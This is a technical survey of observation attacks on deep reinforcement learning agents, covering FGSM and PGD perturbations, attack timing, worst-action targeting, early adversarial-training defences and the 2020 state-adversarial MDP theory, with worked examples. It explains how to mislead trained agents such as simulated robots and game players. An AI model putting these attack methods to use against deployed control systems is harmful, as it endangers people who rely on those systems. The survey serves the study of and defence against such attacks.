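# Observation attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, and the convex-relaxation and Langevin-dynamics defences against them

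## Trained agents, false observations and how an attack is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns what the agent observes into an action. These agents play video games from the pixels on the screen and make simulated robots run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists driving, robotics, network security and energy management among the fields where people hope to use them.

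A change to a neural network's input that is too small for a person to notice can change the output completely. An agent that uses a neural network shares this weakness. In an observation attack, an attacker feeds a trained agent slightly false observations while it works, and the agent responds to a situation that it is not in. Sensor errors can have the same effect. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are slightly off. The paper treats the attacker as the worst error that the sensors could make, so an agent that withstands every attack of a given size also withstands every sensor error of that size.

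### States, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and pays a reward $r_t$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The agent's policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and training looks for a policy with a high discounted return,

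$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value.

Two averages of this return recur throughout the literature. The state value is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards, and the action value is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows its policy after that:

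$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid s_0=s],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a].$$

$Q$ is useful to an attacker because it measures how much expected return the agent loses from a single mistake. If the agent's own action has a $Q$ of 10 in some state and another action has a $Q$ of 2, making the agent take the other action once lowers its expected return by 8. Researchers usually report the total reward over an episode (one run, from the start to a fall, a final score or a time limit), averaged over many episodes. This average is called the natural reward when there is no attack and the attack reward when there is one.

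Nearly all the results in this field concern three training algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN), from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), suits a short list of actions, such as joystick moves. It outputs an estimate of $Q$ for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest estimate. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), handles actions that are real numbers, such as the torque on a joint. One network, the actor, outputs a single exact action, and another, the critic, estimates its $Q$ during training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), outputs a probability distribution and draws the action from it. In control tasks this is normally a bell curve whose centre comes from the network and whose width does not depend on the state. PPO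 is named after its training procedure, which uses a clipped objective to remove the incentive for large changes from one policy to the next. It learns $V$ and not $Q$, so an attacker has no ready-made ranking of bad actions.

### What the attacker may change

An evasion attack takes place after training, when the network's weights are fixed. In true state $s$, the attacker replaces the agent's observation with $\nu(s)$, the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$, and the environment still transitions from $s$. Zhang and colleagues call this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), and in 2020 they used it to develop a theory relating lost reward to changes in the agent's actions.

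Without a limit the attacker could blind the agent, and the problem would be trivial. The standard limit is a box around the true state:

$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\ \lVert \hat s-s\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its coordinates, so the condition allows the attacker to change every coordinate at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. If the observation is $(0.50,\,-0.20)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker may present any pair whose first number is between 0.40 and 0.60 and whose second is between $-0.30$ and $-0.10$. The budget resets at each step, and the standard attacker uses it at every step of the episode.

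A false observation can affect the reward only through the agent's action. Schott and colleagues point out that a perturbation has no effect on the rest of the episode unless it changes what the agent does at that step. If it does, the damage can grow, because the agent reaches a state it would not otherwise have reached and must act there on another false observation. In image classification, by contrast, mislabelling one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

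Evasion differs from poisoning, where the attacker interferes while the agent is still learning. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, studies an attacker who adds a bounded amount to each reward so that the agent learns a policy the attacker has chosen. The damage is in the agent's weights and remains after the attack ends. Evasion also differs from changes to the physics of the environment, such as more friction, a heavier limb or another vehicle that drives differently. The agent then sees correctly, but its actions no longer have their usual effects. A policy that is robust to one of these problems can be fragile under another. The attacks and defences that follow concern only false observations.

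### Searching the box for a harmful observation

The box contains infinitely many observations, and the attacker needs a harmful one quickly. Gradient methods start from a loss $L$, a number that is large when the attacker is succeeding. $L$ might measure how far the agent's action has moved from its normal one, or how close it has come to a particular bad one. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells the attacker how $L$ responds to a small change in each coordinate of the observation $x$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction raises $L$:

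$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Suppose an agent computes a torque $a=2x_1-3x_2$ from the observation $(0.50,\,-0.20)$, which gives 1.6, and an attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$ wants the torque as low as possible. The loss is $-a$ and its gradient is $(-2,\,3)$, so FGSM changes the observation to $(0.40,\,-0.10)$, which lowers the torque to 1.1. The drop of 0.5 is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, $0.1\times(2+3)$. Tiny changes can matter so much because each additional coordinate adds to this sum. With 28,224 inputs, each with a weight of only 0.05, a budget of 1/255 can move the output by about 5.5.

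For a linear function like this one, a single step finds the worst point in the box. Real networks are nonlinear, so a full-size step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. Suppose one coordinate has $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the loss at a shift of $\delta$ is $\delta-10\delta^2$. The gradient at zero is positive, so FGSM moves to $\delta=0.1$, where the loss is zero, the same as with no shift. PGD with steps of 0.025 reaches the maximum loss of 0.025 at $\delta=0.05$ after two steps and stops there. PGD can still stop at a local maximum when the box contains a higher one.

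Both methods need white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit observations and watch the response, but it can still estimate a gradient. In the torque example, raising $x_1$ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the torque from 1.60 to 1.62, so the slope is 2. Schott and colleagues estimate that typical black-box methods need hundreds to thousands of queries per perturbation, whereas FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network and PGD needs tens to hundreds of passes. A black-box attacker may instead train a substitute network and attack that, hoping that the same perturbation also works on the agent. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which came to prominence in 2021 and 2022, can also work without the agent's weights. Researchers still test mostly with white-box attacks,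 because a defence that works only while the agent's weights are secret is a poor basis for a safety claim.

### How far an action distribution has moved

To say that an attack changed the agent's behaviour by a lot, one needs a distance between two action distributions. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|.$$

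($P$ and $Q$ here are distributions, and $Q$ is not the action-value function.) If an agent moves left, stays or moves right with probabilities $(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ on the true observation and $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ on the false one, the distance is $\tfrac12(0.3+0+0.3)=0.3$. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A DQN agent always takes its top action, so its distance is 1 if the perturbation changes that action and 0 otherwise.

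The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs the ratio of the probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

For the same two distributions, the KL divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.4)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)\approx0.25$. The order matters, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.33, and KL has no upper limit. It is convenient because, for two bell curves of equal width $\sigma$ with centres $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the torque agent above were a PPO agent with $\sigma=0.5$, the attack that moved its centre from 1.6 to 1.1 would produce a KL divergence of $0.25/0.5=0.5$.

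The two measures are related by the inequality $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. In the left–stay–right example, the total variation distance is 0.3 and the bound is about 0.36. Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues use the inequality to replace it with KL, and much of the later work does the same. Neither measure is much use directly for DDPG, whose actor outputs one exact action, because even two nearly identical actions have a total variation distance of 1. The plain distance between the actions replaces both measures.

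### The test beds

The experiments mainly use two families of simulated tasks. In the first, which runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator, the agent drives the joints of a simple robot, and in most tasks it is rewarded chiefly for moving forward without falling. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid is the hardest to train. The observation is a list of positions, angles and velocities. These have different units, so researchers normalise them before applying the budget, usually by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.075 then means 7.5 per cent of a coordinate's standard deviation.

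The other family consists of Atari video games, where the observation is an image. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* set the usual format, which stacks four successive frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Zhang and colleagues scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and set $\varepsilon=1/255$, which is one step on the 256-level grey scale and invisible to a person.

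| Task | Numbers in one observation | Budget $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 (DDPG agents) |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 |
| Atari games | 28,224 | 1/255 |

The budgets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have become conventional, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, still use them so that their results are comparable with older ones. Comparing scores across tasks means little, because Pong scores run from $-21$ to $+21$ while a good Walker2d agent collects more than 4,000 points. Tasks with the same name can also differ slightly. Ant observations contain 105 numbers in *Admissable* (2026), but contained 111 in the 2020 experiments.

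### Reading a robustness number

Write $J(\pi\circ\nu)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under attacker $\nu$. The quantity that everyone would like to know is the worst case, the minimum of $J(\pi\circ\nu)$ over all attackers within the budget. No experiment tries all attackers. Each one tried gives a reward that is at least as high as the minimum, so an attack reward is an upper bound on the worst case, and a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that covers every perturbation in the budget at once. When it concerns reward it gives a lower bound $\underline{J}$, and the truth lies between the two:

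$$\underline{J}\ \le\ \min_{\nu}J(\pi\circ\nu)\ \le\ J(\pi\circ\nu_{\text{tried}}).$$

Andam and colleagues showed how far the upper bound can drop by running 2,328 differently configured attackers against each defence on each task, where earlier studies had used between about 30 and 216. On HalfCheetah, agents trained with the defence WocaR-RL alone earned 5,666 without an attack. The strongest of 432 attackers from one family reduced this to 401, and a different family, trained by reinforcement learning, reduced it to $-89$. A study that tried only the first family would have reported 401. Even a search that takes roughly 1,382 processor-hours for one defence on one task gives only an upper bound. Each figure also has sampling error because it is an average over a finite number of episodes, 1,000 for each attacker here and 50 in the 2020 experiments.

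Certificates err in the opposite direction, because they can understate an agent's robustness. Zhang and colleagues report an action certification rate, the share of an agent's decisions that are proven not to change under any perturbation within the budget. On Pong, an ordinary DQN agent scored $-21$, the worst possible result, under a ten-step PGD attack. An agent trained with the PGD version of their defence still scored a perfect 21 under the same attack. Both had a certification rate of zero. The attack had already shown that the ordinary agent's worst case was $-21$, but the defended agent's could be anywhere from $-21$ to 21. A rate of zero means that the method proved nothing, either because the agent is fragile or because the method's bounds are too loose.

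Certificates for the total reward came a year later, when *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) computed lower bounds for agents trained with nine methods and attacked the same agents with PGD. The rewards under attack never fell below the bounds, as expected, and on some tasks the two matched over a wide range of budgets, which gives the exact worst case. In other cases, methods with identical rewards under attack had very different certificates, so ranking them by attack reward alone would have missed the difference.

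These guarantees hold for agents that average their $Q$ estimates or add random noise to their observations. They apply to perturbations within a budget on the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the perturbation's straight-line length. A corner of the Atari box, where all 28,224 pixels are shifted by 1/255, is at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.66 from the true image. An $\ell_2$ certificate with a smaller radius does not cover the whole box.

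## 2017 to 2019: the first attacks, which steer the agent toward a bad action

The first observation attacks on trained agents came from image classification, where FGSM was already a standard tool. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM to agents playing the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and with two algorithms related to PPO, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which, like PPO, output a probability for each action. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best, averaging each score over ten episodes.

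In image classification, the loss for FGSM compares the network's answer with the correct label, but a game has no list of correct moves. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained agent's most probable action $a^*$ on the true observation is the right one, and had the attacker increase

$$L(x)=-\ln\pi(a^*\mid x),$$

which grows as the agent becomes less likely to take that action. DQN needed an adjustment. A tiny change to the image almost never changes the agent's top action, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The attacker therefore converts the $Q$ estimates into probabilities with the softmax function,

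$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{Q(x,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)/T}},$$

with the temperature $T$ set to 1. This conversion serves only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still plays its top action.

In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one step on the 256-level grey scale, so rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the change. An attacker with this budget must alter the numbers inside the agent's software, after it has rescaled the pixels. The later standard budget of 1/255 is about four times larger, and an 8-bit image can store a change of that size. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

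Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the sum of all the changes, which lets the attacker concentrate them on a few pixels. With 28,224 inputs, an average limit of 0.001 per input allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. Of the three kinds of limit they tried, this one allowed the most damaging attacks. In one Pong frame, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

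The attack also worked without access to the target's weights. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and added them to the observations of another agent trained on the same game. These perturbations lowered the score less than ones computed from the target's own weights, and less still when the two agents had been trained with different algorithms. Even then, the score fell substantially in most games.

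### Choosing when to attack

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame. In Pong most of those perturbations are wasted, because a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an A3C agent, which learns an estimate of $V$ alongside its policy. They perturbed a frame only when that estimate was above 1.4, meaning that the agent was close to scoring. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode and did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, with the same budget of 0.001.

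They also found that computing a new perturbation every tenth frame, and reusing it on the frames in between, worked as well as computing one for every frame and took a tenth of the computation. Random noise was a much weaker attack. Noise of up to 0.02 had little effect, though noise of 0.05 had a severe effect. These results all come from one algorithm on one game.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, covered five games and both DQN and A3C. They wrote the timing problem as an optimisation: choose which steps to attack, and with what perturbations, so that the total reward is as low as possible and the number of attacked steps stays under a limit. An episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible timings, and each attack changes what the agent sees later, so an exact solution is out of reach. They used a rule of thumb instead.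 The attacker computes

$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

and attacks when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold. If an agent has four actions and gives each a probability of 0.25, $c$ is zero and the choice probably doesn't matter. If it gives one action 0.90 and another 0.01, $c$ is 0.89 and a mistake is likely to be costly. For DQN, the probabilities again come from a softmax of the $Q$ estimates.

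When the rule selects a time step, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take its least probable action. Lin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches iteratively for a small perturbation that produces a chosen output. They limited the change to 0.007 per pixel, just under two grey levels. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the time steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

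Their second attack, the "enchanting attack", leads the agent to a state the attacker has picked. It needs a separate network that predicts future video frames from the current frame and a list of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, predicts where each would end, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target image, and samples again from a distribution fitted to those. After several rounds, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. The attacker then plans again from the resulting state.

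In three of the five games, the agent reached the target in more than 70 per cent of trials when the target was less than 40 steps away. The attack did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the video predictions less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by random play rather than choosing dangerous states, so the experiment measures how well an attacker can control the agent, not how much reward the agent loses.

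### Aiming at the worst action

The loss that Huang and colleagues used moves the agent away from its best action without regard to which action replaces it. Lin and colleagues chose the replacement. Their attack belongs to a family in which the attacker first fixes a harmful target distribution $P(\cdot\mid s)$ over actions, then looks for the allowed observation that brings the agent's own distribution closest to it:

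$$\nu(s)=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

"Minimal-divergence attack" is a description of this family and not a standard name; papers usually speak of targeted or worst-action attacks.

The attacker still has to decide what $P$ should be. For a DQN agent, the least probable action under the softmax is also the one with the lowest $Q$. For an A3C agent the two can differ, because training may make a slightly inferior action as rare as a disastrous one. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, defined the target by value. They put all the probability on the worst action, $a_w=\arg\min_a Q(s,a)$, and minimised the cross-entropy between this target and the agent's distribution:

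$$J(\hat s)=-\sum_a P(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid\hat s)=-\ln\pi(a_w\mid\hat s).$$

Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $P$. The entropy does not depend on $\hat s$, so minimising $J$ is the same as minimising the divergence. The entropy is zero when $P$ puts all its probability on one action.

To see why the target matters, suppose an agent can move left, stay or move right, with $Q$ values of 10, 9 and 2 in the true state. The attacker can choose between two false observations.

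| Observation | Left ($Q=10$) | Stay ($Q=9$) | Right ($Q=2$) | Expected $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| False, A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| False, B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.6 |

The agent loses 0.4 when an attacker only tries to make "left" less likely and so picks A, but it loses 2.4 when the attacker tries to steer it toward "right" and so picks B.

For double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate $Q$, the attack at each time step runs as follows:

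1. Compute $Q(s,a)$ for every action in the true state, find $a_w$, and convert the $Q$ values into probabilities with the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to the observation and scale it to length 1.
3. Draw a number of random step lengths, and move the observation against the gradient by each of them to get a set of candidates.
4. For each candidate, find the action that the agent would take and look up the $Q$ value of that action in the true state.
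5. Show the agent the candidate with the lowest such value.

The last two steps help when no nearby observation makes the agent take $a_w$, because the attacker can still try for the next-worst action. Pattanaik and colleagues limited the perturbation's Euclidean length rather than the change in each coordinate, but the method works with either limit.

They compared four attacks on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The attack above lowered the reward most. A "naive" attack, which tries random perturbations and keeps the one whose action has the lowest $Q$ in the true state, came second. Both beat Huang and colleagues' version of FGSM and plain gradient descent on $J$, which uses its final observation without checking it against $Q$. Since random guessing with this check did better than gradient descent without it, the check probably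 contributed at least as much as the new loss. In the same experiments, agents that used smooth radial basis functions instead of a deep network were harder to fool.

Pattanaik and colleagues call their attack optimal, but they prove only that the minimum of $J$ is the observation that makes $a_w$ most likely, and a gradient step may miss that minimum. More fundamentally, $Q(s,a)$ measures the effect of a single mistake, whereas the attacker will interfere again at the next step. A mild mistake now may set up a much worse one later, which a one-step attack can't take into account. In 2019, Russo and Proutiere explored training the attacker by reinforcement learning so that it can plan ahead, and others took this idea much further in 2021 and 2022.

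### Continuous actions and the critic

A robot's torques can take infinitely many values, so the attacker cannot list the actions and pick the worst. Pattanaik and colleagues instead attacked DDPG agents using the agents' own critics. The attacker can use the actor to calculate how a change in the observation affects the action $a=\pi(s)$, then use the critic to calculate how that change in the action affects the estimated return.

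Zhang and colleagues found an error in the gradient. Write $s^0$ for the true state and $s^k$ for the false observation after $k$ steps of the search. The agent is really in $s^0$, so the attacker should minimise $Q(s^0,\pi(s^k))$, the value of taking the misled action in the true state. The 2017 algorithm instead took the gradient of $Q(s^k,\pi(s^k))$, the value of taking that action in a state where the agent is not. The corrected search is

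$$s^{k+1}=\operatorname{proj}_{B(s^0)}\!\left(s^k-\eta\,\nabla_{s^k}Q(s^0,\pi(s^k))\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the projection keeps the observation in the box, as in PGD.

The error can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose the observation is a single number $s$, the distance to a goal, and the agent pushes forward with force $a=2s$. Let $Q(s,a)=a-3s$, so the value rises with force and falls with distance. The true distance is 0.5, and the attacker can change the observation by at most 0.1. Without an attack, $a=1$ and the value is $-0.5$. An attacker using the faulty gradient differentiates $Q(s,\pi(s))=2s-3s=-s$ and so raises the observed distance to 0.6. The agent then pushes with a force of 1.2, which helps it by raising its true value to $-0.3$. The correct gradient, with the true distance fixed at 0.5, is that of $2s-1.5$. Following it, the attacker lowers the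 observed distance to 0.4, which reduces the true value to $-0.7$.

Pattanaik and colleagues' algorithm chooses among its candidates using the correct quantity, $Q(s^0,\pi(\hat s))$. But the candidates all lie along the faulty direction, and in this example they all help the agent. Zhang and colleagues report that the corrected version was more successful.

Even the corrected attack depends on the quality of the critic. If the critic's estimates are poor, or change sharply when the action changes slightly, their gradient points in an arbitrary direction and the attack fails. The agent does not use its critic after training, so this failure is little evidence of the agent's robustness. Two agents that behave identically could get very different robustness scores because one had a worse critic.

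PPO learns only $V$, so it has no suitable critic. An attacker can instead look for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat s)$, but this repeats the error in the faulty gradient, because $V(\hat s)$ is the value of being in state $\hat s$ and the agent is still in $s^0$. In the distance example, $V(s)=-s$, so this attacker would also present 0.6 and help the agent.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements show that the $V$-based workaround can make an agent look more robust than it is. An ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d scored 4,620 with no attack, 4,589 under the $V$-based attack and 4,480 under random perturbations. But one of the new attacks they introduced in 2020, which does not need the agent's own critic, reduced its score to 914. On Hopper, the $V$-based attack cut the reward from 3,168 to 1,799, while the new attack cut it to 779.

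### The first defences: training on attacked frames

The obvious defence was to train the agent under attack. Kos and Song continued training their Pong agent while perturbing every frame with either random noise or FGSM. With enough perturbation during retraining, the agent withstood some levels of FGSM, including perturbations larger than those used in retraining. They warned that other attack methods might still succeed.

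Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, tested how often a DQN agent's frames can be perturbed during training before it fails to recover. They used Pong and Breakout. Late in training, they began to perturb each frame with a fixed probability, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' scores fell and then recovered. At 0.8 and 1, they did not recover during the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that agents recover only once perturbed frames make up enough of the stored experience from which DQN draws its training samples. The agents that recovered played almost as well as before on clean frames, and better than ordinary agents when FGSM perturbed every frame.

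These results are now of historical interest. According to Zhang and colleagues, the defence improved the Pong score from $-21$ to about $-5$, where the maximum is $+21$, so the defended agent still lost. The attack used in the test, single-step FGSM, was also weak. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own agent in this way, with half the frames under attack, and tested it with ten-step PGD, it scored $-21$ on Pong, no better than an undefended agent. Its score without an attack had dropped from 21 to about 10. On BankHeist, the defended agent scored 9 under attack, compared with 56 for the undefended one.

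The same method failed more completely for PPO. An agent attacked during half its training steps scored $-11$ on Walker2d even without an attack. It had trained against the attack based on $V$, which chooses perturbations by the wrong criterion. Pattanaik and colleagues also retrained agents under their attack and reported large gains, but they tested the agents on changes in mass, length and friction, not on false observations. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) states that none of these early schemes guarantees any improvement under attack.

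In 2017, Kos and Song mapped how an agent's action changed around a single Pong frame. They moved away from the frame in the direction of the attack and in a random direction at right angles to it, and coloured each point by the action the agent took there. For the original agent, the map was a patchwork in which tiny steps changed the action. The patches appeared even more fragmented after retraining, whether on noise or on FGSM.

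## 2020: a theory that ties lost reward to changes in the agent's actions

Retraining on attacked frames prepares an agent, at best, for the attack used in the retraining. Zhang and colleagues instead started from the decision problem, asking how much reward a given policy can lose to the worst possible adversary and which policies lose the least. The answers led them to a training penalty that does not depend on any particular attack.

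### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

An SA-MDP is a six-tuple $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,B,R,p,\gamma)$. It has the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, plus the perturbation set $B$, where $B(s)$ contains the observations that the adversary may present in state $s$. In experiments $B(s)$ is the usual box, but the theory allows any set of states. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's choice $\nu(s)\in B(s)$ is deterministic, depends only on the current state and does not change over time.

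The partially observable MDP, the older model of an agent that cannot see the true state, assumes that each state produces each observation with a fixed probability, as a noisy sensor would. This assumption does not fit an adversary, who studies the policy and then picks the observation that harms it most.

Let $\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\nu$. For the worst adversary $\nu^*$, this value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

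$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s')\big].$$

For each allowed observation $\hat s$, the adversary works out how the agent would act on it, then adds the reward for those actions in the true state $s$ to the value of the next state under continued attack. It presents the observation with the lowest total. Pattanaik and colleagues used the ordinary $Q$, which leaves out those later attacks.

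Zhang and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to it. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. They also prove that finding the worst adversary is itself an ordinary MDP. The fixed agent becomes part of the environment, the adversary's action is the observation it presents, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state, so a fixed agent has one deterministic adversary that is worst from every state.

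The repeated calculation has to try every allowed observation in every state, so it is possible only when there are few of both. It is impossible even for Hopper, which has 11 real-valued inputs. For larger tasks, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), from the same group, uses this equivalence to train an adversary by reinforcement learning.

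### Three states and no best policy

Finding the best policy is harder than finding the worst adversary, and Zhang and colleagues show why with a small example that has three states and two actions. Action 1 stays in the same state and gives a reward of 1 in $S_2$ and $S_3$ but 0 in $S_1$. Action 2 moves through the states in the cycle $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to S_1$ and gives a reward of 1 only when leaving $S_1$. (The transition list in the paper's appendix contains misprints, but these rules reproduce the paper's reported values.) The adversary may present any state as any other. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99)=100$.

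Without an attack, the best policy is to move in $S_1$ and stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$. It earns a reward of 1 at every step and has a value of 100 from every state. The adversary can reduce that value to 0 from every state by presenting $S_2$ when the agent is in $S_1$, and $S_1$ when it is in $S_2$ or $S_3$. The agent then stays in $S_1$ and moves in the other two states, earning nothing at any step.

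Iterating the Bellman equation gives the same result. The initial estimate is 100 for every state. In $S_1$, the true observation makes the agent move, which is worth $1+0.99\times100=100$, while the false one makes it stay, which is worth $0+0.99\times100=99$. The adversary picks the false observation, so the new estimate is 99, and the same calculation gives 99 in the other two states. The next pass gives 98.01. The estimates converge to zero, falling below 1 after 459 passes.

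Now suppose the agent ignores its observation and flips a coin. In each state one action pays 1 and the other pays 0, so it earns 0.5 per step on average and is worth 50 from everywhere. The adversary can do nothing, because the agent acts in the same way whatever it sees. Any policy that ignores the observation has this immunity, but its value depends on what it does:

| Policy | Worst case from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
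|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

From $S_1$, the coin-flip policy beats all eight deterministic policies, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one. Six of the eight stay on some observations and move on others, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action, and they are worth 0. The other two, "always stay" and "always move", also do worse than the coin flip from $S_1$.

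Random policies do not solve the problem either. A policy that was best from every state would have to match "always stay" from $S_2$ and $S_3$, where it is worth 100. To earn 1 at every step, the agent must never move while it is in $S_2$. But the adversary may present any of the three observations in $S_2$, so the agent must stay on all three. The policy is then "always stay", which is worth 0 from $S_1$, where the coin is worth 50. So no stationary policy (one that depends only on the current observation) is best in every state. In the last two rows of the table, staying more often raises the value from $S_2$ and $S_3$ but lowers it from $S_1$.

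### What memory and a known start change

Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent that remembers past observations could avoid the trade-off. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can't, using the same three states. To earn anything from $S_1$, an agent that keeps seeing $S_1$ must eventually risk a move. An adversary can show the same sequence of observations to an agent in $S_3$. That agent makes the same move, gives up a reward of 1, and ends with less than the 100 it could have had.

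The difficulty disappears if the policy need not be best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that once the probabilities of the starting states are known, some policy with memory achieves the highest worst-case return. If the agent in the example always starts in $S_1$, it can earn the full 100 by moving once and then staying forever, whatever it sees. The same plan would earn 99 from $S_2$ and nothing from $S_3$. Without memory, the agent can guarantee no more than about 60.7 from $S_1$. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) takes a similar approach for groups of agents, maximising the worst-case value averaged over the starting states.

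Allowing memory does not always help the agent, because the adversary can use it too. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues built, the agent's guaranteed value falls from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gain memory. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway with two easily confused starting screens, the guaranteed value rises from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 when there is no adversary. These values come from exact methods for small problems, and the solving time grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps.

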